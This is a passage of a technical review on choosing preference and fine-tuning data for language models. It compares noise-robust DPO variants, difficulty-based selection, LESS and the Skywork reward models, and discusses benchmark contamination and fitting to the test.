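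DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels conflict most with the model's implicit rewards. Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues, reduces the influence of these pairs by multiplying each pair's weight by σ(M_im)^γ, where M_im is the implicit reward gap and γ is a positive constant. When γ is 1, the weight of a pair with a gap of −4 drops from 0.98 to less than 0.02. The method also uses low values of σ(M_im) to flag suspect labels, and Fujisawa and colleagues report that deleting the flagged pairs from HH improved results for several training methods.

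*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the gap to split each pair's weight between three possibilities: a correct label, a flipped label, and a tie. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, reversed DPO and a term that discourages any strong preference. The average tie weight was only slightly higher on pairs where annotators disagreed (0.090) than on pairs where they were unanimous (0.081).

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed). A pair with a reliability of one half has no effect. The method lowers a pair's reliability only when the model contradicts the label clearly enough. Luo and colleagues compared these methods using Qwen2.5 1.5B and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows each model's win rate against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three seeds.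 cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Flipped labels clearly hurt ordinary DPO, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss. In this test cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO, although *When Human Preferences Flip* found it moderately resilient when the flips depended on the example. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), variants of another noise-tolerant loss did slightly worse than ordinary methods at the lower of two noise levels but better at the higher one.

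### Finding errors is not the same as gaining from their removal

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, in the last two rows of the table, do surprisingly well. Undoing every injected flip would only bring a model back to DPO on the original labels, which scores 50% by definition, yet both methods score above that. They might be correcting UltraFeedback's own errors, which nobody has marked. But Luo and colleagues found that, with 20% of the labels flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, the share expected by chance. For RW-DPO, the share was 43%.

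This difference in accuracy didn't visibly affect the results, since the two methods' average win rates with flipped labels were 54.0 and 54.1. Both also predicted clean preferences slightly less accurately than ordinary DPO. Their gains therefore probably come largely from something other than repaired labels, such as how far training moves the model or what kind of response the judge scores highly.

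Cho and colleagues report better detection. With 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Their diagnostic tests corrupted hard pairs instead of random ones, which may explain the better detection. When they removed only the option to reverse a label, the method's average win rate against DPO fell from 58.97 to 51.62. If the measurements by Luo and colleagues hold here too, reversal can help even when it is applied to the wrong pairs, so this drop may not mean that reversed labels were the problem.

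Even a selector that finds errors much better than chance may barely improve the data. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 12% of the others. At those rates, deleting every flagged pair from a pool of 20,000 with 4,000 flips would remove 1,200 flipped pairs and 1,920 correct ones, leaving 16,880 pairs, of which 16.6% are still wrong. By the formula above, the data would go from being worth 7,200 clean pairs to about 7,540, an increase of less than 5%. If the model's score then rose by several points, removing the errors would probably not be the reason.

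In *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify text. They scored each training example by the distance between its label and the model's predicted probabilities, then removed the 30% with the lowest scores and a few percent with the highest. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained on the remaining 66% was more accurate than one trained on the full dataset.

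Some of the highest-scoring examples were clearly mislabelled, such as an AG News report about a kidnapping in Gaza City labelled as sports. Fayyaz and colleagues call this group "Noise / Hard" because it also includes correctly labelled but difficult examples, and removing either kind could have caused the gain on MNLI. In AG News, the other dataset, the highest-scoring examples were mostly errors, but removing them gave no gain over the full set.

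A better test keeps the examples and changes their labels. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues took pairs that had failed their checks, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and put them back into the training data. The reward models improved at every stage, and the final 8B model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If most of these pairs had been labelled correctly and were just hard or redundant, swapping them should have done harm, so many of the labels were probably reversed. The increase in dataset size seems unlikely to explain the gain by itself, because in an earlier experiment a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not beat the one trained on the small starting set.

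These results are for reward models, which are tested on how well they judge responses, so wrong labels may matter more to them than to a chat model. The gain also depended on how the labels were checked. In the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human checking raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. In another comparison, annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools.

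## Correct examples that still hurt

Even a correctly labelled example may harm a model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that training on examples too hard for a model makes it worse, and that larger models can handle harder ones. If so, the best subset depends on the model, and a developer who has checked every label still has a reason to discard some examples.

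### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues first checked that a pair's difficulty is consistent across training runs. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the step after which the model's implicit gap stayed above a fixed value, meaning that the model reliably preferred the chosen response. Across 40 runs, with four models and ten samples of training data for each, the models learned the pairs in much the same order. Recording this step takes a lot of compute, so their selection method uses the loss on held-out pairs instead. The two measures correlate at about 0.93.

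The method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Do the same with two more random splits, which makes six reference models.
3. Score each pair by its average DPO loss under the three reference models that did not train on it.
4. Keep the half of the pool with the lowest loss, and train the final model on those pairs in order from easy to hard.

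The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for models trained on UltraFeedback. Label flipping reverses the pairs that ArmoRM, a reward model, identifies as mislabelled. Label smoothing is the cDPO loss with an assumed error rate of 40%.

| Training | Mistral 7B, raw win rate | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw win rate | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full pool | 12.5 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
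| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with label flipping | 13.1 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Selective DPO, easiest 50% | 28.9 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 24.9 |

These gains are much larger than those of most selectors for preference data. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random half of the pool, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from using fewer pairs and how much from choosing which pairs to keep. Gao and colleagues' experiment on training order partly separates the two effects. With four models and two datasets, they compared DPO on all pairs in random order, on all pairs sorted from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Halfway through a run on all pairs in random order, a model has seen a random half of the pool, so that checkpoint is a rough random control. Training on easy pairs, sorted or not, consistently gave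 better results than training on randomly ordered pairs from the whole pool, and models trained on sorted pairs got worse when they reached the hard ones.

### Hard pairs or wrong labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the decline. They sorted Argilla-7k, a set of about 7,000 pairs, by held-out loss and reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Mistral 7B still declined, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

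But reversing every label in a group also corrupts the correct ones. If 30% of the hardest pairs were mislabelled before the reversal, 70% would be mislabelled after it. The test could show an improvement only if more than half of the group's labels were wrong, which would be over 20% of the dataset.

Flipping labels based on a reward model's scores avoids this problem, but the result depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the method reverses every label that conflicts with ArmoRM's scores, the resulting labels are ArmoRM's. If 10% of the original labels are wrong, flipping lowers the error rate only if ArmoRM is right more than 90% of the time. Mistral's gain of 0.6 points therefore doesn't show that there were few errors to fix.

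The difficulty score can't distinguish between the two explanations either. Held-out loss is −log σ(M_im), where M_im is the implicit reward gap. The loss is 0.13 for a gap of 2, 0.69 for a gap of zero and 2.13 for a gap of −2. When a pair's loss is above 0.69, a model trained on other pairs from the pool prefers the rejected response. Hölder-DPO uses the same kind of signal to flag suspect labels.

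Ranking by held-out loss is thus close to ranking by implicit gap, largest first, as BeeS does with one of its two signals. Qi and colleagues rank the smallest gaps first, and they got their best results by keeping the hardest 10% to 15% of pairs. Selective DPO did poorly in their comparison when it kept a tenth of the pool, but Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping a very small share leaves only the simplest pairs and lowers the score.

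The sample pairs that Gao and colleagues publish support both explanations. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels look correct and the tasks require skill, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled", unlike the rest of the data, or conceptually complex. One of these prompts asks the model to add punctuation to a short phrase. The rejected response does that, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery of the Inside Passage. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses are full of giggling and emojis, but in some of the hardest pairs, the chosen response has a similar gushing style. Those labels would be hard for a model that has learned the pool's usual preference, because they contradict it.

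Still, random errors probably can't explain the whole gain. By the formula for random flips, even a perfectly clean half beats the full pool only if at least about 15% of the labels are wrong, but Cleanlab flagged 6% of UltraFeedback. Errors that all push in the same direction could do more damage at a lower rate.

### Better on chat, worse on mathematics

Part of Selective DPO's gain over DPO comes from the longer responses it tends to produce, which judges often favour. Correcting for length reduces its lead from 16.4 points to 12.0 for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama.

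The share of data kept is also partly fitted to the test. Gao and colleagues chose 50% after seeing win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with ArmoRM as the judge, and they suggest that other developers tune the share on AlpacaEval 2. Tuning the share this way inflates the results on AlpacaEval. The 50% share still helped on Arena-Hard, where the win rate rose from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

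Selective DPO can do worse on tests with fixed answers. Mistral scored 30.4 on GSM8K after DPO on the full pool, but 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the filter removed many mathematics pairs and because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the scoring program couldn't read. When they kept 60% of the pool instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6.

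Adding another tenth of the pool, which the method had classed as too hard, almost doubled the mathematics score. Averaged over six fixed-answer benchmarks, the 60% version scored 62.07, compared with 60.50 for full-pool DPO and 58.41 for the 50% version. Three of the four models did worse with the 50% share than with full-pool DPO. So whether a pair is harmful depends on the test as well as the model. Difficulty-based selection also tends to give poor coverage, as Pandia and colleagues found for instruction data, and this explains the loss in mathematics more simply than limited capacity does.

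### Model size

The evidence about capacity comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, sorted from easy to hard. They trained each model over ten runs and fitted a curve to the win rates. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

This fits the idea that larger models can learn from harder examples, but label noise could also explain it. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. A large model that ranks almost all of these pairs last can keep nearly 85% of the pool, while a small model that mixes them with hard but correct pairs has to stop earlier to avoid them. Gao and colleagues also found that a 7B model did slightly worse with a ranking from 3B reference models than with its own. The 3B ranking may have been a poor guide to what the 7B model could learn, or it may have been worse at separating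 out the wrong labels.

To settle this, researchers could have experts verify the hardest pairs, train models of each size on only the verified ones, and check whether the small models still get worse.

### The same pairs under another loss

The loss function may be part of the problem. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a preference pair as harder when its two responses have closer ratings in the dataset. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than one point. They divided the pool into three levels of difficulty, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose with each easier set, with and without length control. The sets were the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

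When the two responses in a preference pair are nearly identical, DPO can make the preferred one less likely, a failure called "likelihood displacement". The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. With nearly identical responses, almost any change that lowers the probability of one also lowers the other's.

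Their method, MixDPO, first trains on the easier pairs with DPO. It then uses SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than half a point, ignoring the rejected responses. This did better than discarding the hard pairs. The model can evidently learn something from examples that are harmful under DPO, so those examples don't simply exceed its capacity.

SFT is an easier task, however, because the model only has to imitate a good response, not distinguish it from one almost as good. A wrong label also matters less in SFT when both responses are about equally good, so the result doesn't rule out label noise. Pang and colleagues add that the SFT stage counteracts the drift toward overly long responses, which could explain some of the improvement in length-controlled win rate.

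### When hard, easy or all examples are best

Dohmatob and colleagues study the same question in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and three lists of weights determine what happens to it:

- The data generator gives x the training label y = sign(x·w_g).
- The true label, which the test uses, is sign(x·w_*).
- The selector judges difficulty by |x·w_o|, the distance of x from its own decision boundary. Inputs close to the boundary are hard.

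The learner fits a linear classifier to the kept examples by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. It never sees w_o.

Three cosines between these weights describe the quality of the data and the selector: ρ between w_g and w_*, ρ_* between w_o and w_*, and ρ_g between w_o and w_g. The generator mislabels a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the inputs, so when ρ is 0.9, about 14% of the labels are wrong.

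Let the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d both grow, with d/n approaching a constant φ. The test error then approaches

E = (1/π) arccos(|m₀| / √ν₀)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. Dohmatob and colleagues give formulas for m₀ and ν₀ in terms of φ, the penalty, the three cosines and a few averages that describe the selection rule. The same formulas hold, with different averages, for a selector that also drops examples whose labels differ from its predictions.

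The main theorem compares selection rules that keep the same share p of the data. It assumes that examples far outnumber dimensions (φ → 0), that the penalty is negligible, that ρ_g is positive, and that the rule treats both sides of the boundary alike. The rule with the lowest test error is then:

- keep hard, |x·w_o| ≤ α, if ρ → 1 and ρ_* → 1
- keep easy, |x·w_o| ≥ α, if ρ < 1 and ρ_* → 1

where α is the cutoff that keeps a share p. With an excellent selector, correct labels favour hard examples and unreliable labels favour easy ones.

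The theorem doesn't settle whether to discard anything, because it fixes p in advance. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore plotted the error against the share kept, for hard examples and for random ones. Keeping everything was best when data was scarce or the generator was poor. A small set of hard examples won only when data was abundant and the labels were correct. (The stated settings for the correct-label plots can't all be right. If w_g equals w_*, the selector must make the same angle with both, yet the cosines given are 0.5 and 1.)

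In this theory, easy examples are better when data is plentiful because keeping them avoids many wrong labels. The generator mislabels inputs that lie between its boundary and the true one, so its mistakes are concentrated among hard inputs. The learner's capacity doesn't matter, because a linear classifier can represent the true rule exactly. The theorem therefore fits the results of Gao and colleagues best if many of their hardest pairs were mislabelled, which is the explanation they reject.

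Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted switch from easy to hard images in an experiment with ImageNet photographs. They trained an image classifier, used it to label images and choose among them, and trained a new model on the chosen images and their labels. Choosing easy images worked better when the first classifier had learned from 160,000 images, while choosing hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

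#### The hardest 2N examples

A newer paper, *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026), develops a similar theory with stronger proofs. For N input dimensions and P examples, it finds the best possible selection rule in two extreme cases. In both, all the labels are correct and the selector knows the true boundary.

When the number of examples P is far larger than the number of dimensions N, the best rule keeps only about 2N examples, from two thin bands close to the boundary, one on each side. The test error is about 0.23 N/P, whereas with the full pool it shrinks only as √(N/P). With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the formulas give an error of 2.4% for the full pool, about 21% for a random 200 examples and 0.23% for the best 200. Keeping the hardest examples gives a slightly higher error, 0.27%, because it includes inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary.

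When N is far larger than P, the best rule keeps the easiest 54%. Here correct examples really do cause harm, and the reason is fairly simple. The learned weights are close to a sum of the kept inputs, each multiplied by its label. An input at distance t from the boundary adds t to the sum in the true direction, plus noise in all the other directions, and the noise is about the same size whatever t is. A hard example therefore adds as much noise as an easy one but less signal. If a share p is kept, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to √p times the average distance:

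| Examples kept | √p | Average distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Easiest 54% | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Random 54% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Every label is correct, yet the selected subset beats the full pool, which in turn beats a random subset. The improvement is small because all three classifiers are barely better than guessing when data is this scarce. When the selector has little information about the true boundary, using all the data is best.

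Neither case transfers directly to language models. A selector with access to the true boundary already has the solution, and its choice of examples passes some of that information to the learner. Dohmatob also links the slow improvement of full-data training to losses without an exponential tail, such as squared error. The logarithmic losses in SFT and DPO have such a tail, so training on the full dataset may waste less data with these losses.

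### A thousand examples on AIME

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain two apparently conflicting sets of results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 questions. They list an average accuracy of 56.7% after training on 1,000 selected examples and 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000. On hard questions, they list 28.4% for 1,000 examples and 64.9% for a million. They argue that a few hard examples work better for most of the test, where the base model is a strong generator, but that more data works better for the hard questions, where it is a weak one. These figures come from different studies with different training sets, and the conflict is less clear in the original papers.

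*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies supporting the "less is more" view, started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. It removed those that a 7B model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that much stronger models often failed, balanced across topics. Fine-tuning on the remaining 817 gave 57.1% on AIME, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about 100 times as much data. That model was trained on a different dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that a subset can beat the full pool it was drawn from.

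Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did compare a subset with its pool. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After removing badly formatted questions and any that Qwen2.5 7B or 32B could solve, they sampled 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several versions of the data:

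| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

In this like-for-like test, the full pool is ahead on AIME by one question out of 30. The selected-subset model's 56.7% includes an extra technique, which appends the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, while the pool's 53.3% does not. Without the technique, the size effect is −16.6 points, the selection effect is +13.3 and the net gain is −3.3. Selection recovered most of the accuracy lost by using less data, and training took 7 GPU hours instead of 394. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in the subset's favour to 20 in the pool's.

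The theory also fits these datasets only loosely. Its account of AIME treats the base model as the generator, whereas Gemini wrote the reasoning for s1. Only 53.6% of the answers in the selected 1,000 were correct by the researchers' own grading. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

The hard-question figures come from *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, in which Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces, using only those that reached a correct answer. They also included two public models that others had trained on larger sets. Their table lists 64.6% for the model trained on the largest set, slightly below the figure that Dohmatob and colleagues print.

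| Training examples | All 30 questions | 12 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 | 38.5 |
| 5,000 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
| 20,000 | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 64.2 | 47.9 |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 71.7 | 64.6 |

More data improved scores on both the whole test and the hard questions, though not every increase helped. So the contrast between average and hard performance mostly disappears when both scores come from the same models. Sun and colleagues put four even harder questions in a separate "extremely hard" group, where accuracy stayed at or near zero with all of these training sets.

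They also tested choosing about 1,000 examples whose questions most resembled the medium and hard AIME questions. This raised the overall score only from 55.7 to 56.0, even though the selection used the test questions. Choosing the least similar examples lowered it to 49.6.

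## Subsets that resemble the test or suit the judge

When Sun and colleagues chose training questions that resembled the test questions, the score barely changed. Other subsets have shifted toward the test with larger effects, sometimes without anyone intending the shift. Such a shift could let a subset beat its pool even if every label in the pool were correct and no example were too hard.

### Four ways to fit a test

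A subset can come to fit a test through:

- Copied test items. The training data contains prompts or answers from the test, so the model can partly rely on memory.
- Matched topics and formats. The subset has a larger share of the kinds of question that the test asks, or of answers in the form that the test expects.
- Matched response style. The responses have the length, tone or layout that a judge model tends to score highly, whatever the question.
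- Selection by score. The developers try several selectors or thresholds and keep whichever gives the best benchmark result.

Copying is the least likely of these explanations for a subset beating the full pool. Any test item in the subset is also in the pool, and models trained on each for the same number of epochs train on that item equally often. Copying favours the subset only if the selector keeps the copied items and drops other data that would have weakened their effect.

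Choosing a selector by its test score inflates the result even if the selected data doesn't resemble the test. Suppose ten selectors are equally good, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above their true level. Training again with the winning selector would remove this gain. It would not remove a gain that depends on the particular test questions, as when developers tune Selective DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Removing that gain requires scoring the model on a test that wasn't used to make the choice.

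Matching topics and formats is legitimate if the test represents the intended use and the score excludes the items used to guide the selection. A company that wants a model to answer questions about insurance policies should prefer training data that helps with such questions. The result misleads people who read it as a measure of general quality. Suppose a subset raises a model's accuracy in mathematics from 50% to 60% and lowers it on everything else from 70% to 60%. On a test that is four-fifths mathematics, the score rises from 54% to 60%. For users whose questions are one-fifth mathematics, accuracy falls from 66% to 60%.

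### LESS, or matching on purpose

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts with a few examples of a target task and selects data from the pool that should lower the model's loss on those examples.

The idea starts from a single training step. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how the loss on example z changes as each weight changes. If the model takes a small step on z with learning rate η, its loss on a target example z′ changes by approximately

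−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in a similar direction, so that the step which helps with z also helps with z′. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each gradient using earlier ones, so LESS replaces ∇ℓ(z) with Adam's update Γ(z). It also replaces the dot product with the cosine similarity and adds up the result over several saved versions of the model:

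Inf(z, z′) = Σ η_i cos(∇ℓ(z′; θ_i), Γ(z; θ_i))

Here θ_i is the model's weights after epoch i and η_i is the average learning rate in that epoch.

The method uses the cosine because the dot product favours short responses. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, and the gradient of that average tends to be smaller for longer responses. For example, if the target gradient is (3, 4) and two pool examples have updates of (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8), both updates point in exactly the target's direction and have a cosine of 1 with it. Their dot products with the target are 50 and 5, so the dot product would favour the first example, which probably has the shorter response. When Xia and colleagues used the dot product, the selector heavily favoured short examples and the trained models did markedly worse.

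The full method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, and save it after each epoch.
2. Compute the update for every pool example at each saved point, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
3. Average the gradients of the target examples within each subtask, and compute every pool example's influence on each subtask.
4. Give each pool example its highest score on any subtask, keep the top 5%, and train the final model on those.

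The pool had about 270,000 examples, none obviously from the target tasks. The targets were MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, a test of reading comprehension in nine languages. To select data, LESS used five examples for each MMLU subject, three for each BBH task and one for each TyDiQA language. Training on the selected 5% often beat training on the full pool. Data selected by a small model also worked for larger models and models from other families.

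This is good evidence that much of a mixed pool can be unhelpful for a given task. It doesn't show that the selected 5% is better data in general, because LESS selects a new subset for each target. The subset selected for reading comprehension may be poor for mathematics, and a reading comprehension score can't show that. RDS+ also needs example queries, and its results depended heavily on the choice of queries.

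When training on the 5% of examples that LESS selects beats training on the full dataset, the result doesn't show why the other 95% were less useful. An example can score low because it concerns another topic, or because its answer is wrong and pushes the model away from the right answers on the target task. Earlier researchers used almost the same formula to find mislabelled data. LESS therefore selects examples that match the target and also removes some errors, and its scores don't distinguish between the two effects.

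### The Skywork preference set

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which developers could check for copied items afterward. They cut a pool of about 378,000 preference pairs to 82,000, which they call the 80K set, and used it to train reward models. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses to a prompt higher. The overall score averages four categories: chat, "chat hard", safety and reasoning.

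About 93% of the pool came from Magpie, a group of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. The selector ranked Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two responses, and kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in code and the top 10% of the rest. The researchers also manually lowered the scores of data from weaker models by 0.05 or 0.1 so that data from stronger models would rank higher. They call this "empirically effective" and didn't look for the best adjustment.

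The 27B model took first place on the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team later found that some of the benchmark's prompts also appeared in the training data. Nathan Lambert (natolambert), in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, published the matches, a cleaned dataset and the script that found the matches. The script flags training prompts that share a run of at least seven words with a test prompt. It flagged 5,402 prompts in the Skywork set, which matched 673 RewardBench prompts.

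Most of the flagged prompts came from Magpie Ultra, which Llama 3.1 405B had written. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that the model reproduced them when asked to invent new ones. If so, test items got into the dataset without anyone copying them.

Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which reduced the number of flagged prompts from 5,402 to 445, and retrained the models. The table shows RewardBench scores for reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. Preference 700K is a separate mixture of public datasets.

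| Training data | 8B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Selected 82,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Selected, overlap removed, 77,000 | 93.1 | 94.3 |

With the overlapping prompts removed, the subset's lead over the full pool grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points for the smaller model and from 1.2 to 1.7 for the larger one. The comparison slightly favors the cleaned subset because the pool still contained those prompts, and if removing them helps the subset, it might also help the pool. Retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, which could account for part of the roughly half-point increase.

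The location of the overlap is stronger evidence that copying didn't produce the lead. Of the 673 matched test prompts, 530 were about mathematics or code, which belong to the reasoning category. If copying had been helping, the removal should have lowered the reasoning score, but the score rose from 96.2 to 96.7 for the 8B model and from 96.1 to 98.1 for the 27B model.

The cleaned set still matched 460 of the test prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore tried removing every pair with a match, and the results were virtually identical. The script compares only prompts, and the responses in Magpie were new, so the reward models had probably not seen the responses they had to rank in RewardBench.

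#### More weight on the hard cases

If copying didn't produce the lead, a different mix of data might have. Most of the subset's advantage over the pool came from the chat-hard category, where the score rose from 84.5 to 87.3 at 8B and from 87.5 to 91.4 at 27B. The reasoning score fell slightly at both sizes, even though the selector favoured mathematics and code.

Chat hard contains rejected responses that look good but miss the point of the prompt. OffsetBias, one of the pool's smaller sources, similarly contains well-formed rejected responses with specific errors that are hard to spot. Its 8,504 pairs made up about 2% of the pool but 10% of the subset, because the selector removed pairs from Magpie and none from OffsetBias. This larger share could plausibly have raised the chat-hard score without copied items or better labels. A random subset of 82,000 pairs would have been a useful control,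 since it would have kept OffsetBias at about 2%, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Selection by score may also have contributed. After releasing the models, Liu and colleagues filtered the set again to 66,000 pairs and reached 96.3 with the 27B model. Adding back 20,000 discarded pairs raised this to 96.8. They did not release these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores came from overfitting or a better reward signal.

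### Whether the RewardBench gains carried over

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues tested their own 2024 models and others on six newer benchmarks as well. The last column shows the average across those six, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Six newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Preference 700K | 85.6 | 65.9 |
| Skywork 8B, original | 92.5 | 66.4 |
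| Skywork 8B, overlap removed | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork 27B, original | 93.8 | 66.6 |
| Skywork 27B, overlap removed | 94.3 | 67.4 |

On RewardBench, the original 8B model beats the one trained on Preference 700K by almost seven points. On the newer tests it leads by only about half a point, and the cleaned 8B model trails the Preference 700K model. The training settings differed, so small differences mean little, but most of the seven-point lead is missing on the newer tests. The comparison leaves out the model trained on the 378,000-pair pool, so it can't show whether the subset kept its smaller lead over its own pool.

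Liu and colleagues studied 31 leading open reward models and found that an increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently bring higher scores on other tests. They also found that 16 of the benchmark's top 20 models used the same base model or very similar training data. When many teams build on whatever did best on one test, the field can end up selecting by score on that test, even if each team tries only a few options.

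#### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for reward models. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, and the researchers checked them for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. In five of the six categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

Models score about 20 points lower on the new test. Part of the drop comes from the test's format, not overfitting. If a reward model ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 83% of the time. This could explain more than half of the original Skywork 27B model's drop from 93.8 to 75.8.

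Its rank held up better than its score. It comes sixth in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, 1.4 points behind the best. It did particularly well on safety and on "focus", a category modelled on the old chat-hard one, and beat Claude Opus 4 on both. It scored 73.7 on factuality, which the first RewardBench did not cover, while Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7. So the model seems to have learned skills from its training data that work on new prompts, but mostly the kinds that the first benchmark measured.

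Malik and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained reward models. The Skywork data helped most with focus and safety, while a preference mixture from Tulu helped with factuality. For every base model, training on both gave a better average than training on either alone. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench also matched less closely for other teams' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained, which could mean that some developers had fitted their models to the first version.

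#### Training a chat model with the reward

A reward model's main purpose is to train other models. Liu and colleagues used several of theirs for reinforcement learning and averaged the resulting chat models' scores on four judged tests:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 8B, cleaned | 93.1 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
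| Skywork 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The cleaned 8B model and the 4B model from the second series score almost the same on RewardBench, but training with the 8B model lowered Llama's score by 1.6 points, while training with the 4B model raised it by 5.0. The four reward models rank in the same order on RewardBench 2 as in the final results, though four models are too few to prove much.

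Malik and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu mixture. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from Tulu's. Here, matching the reward model's training data to its intended use helped in a way that no general benchmark would show.

#### Five repeated letters

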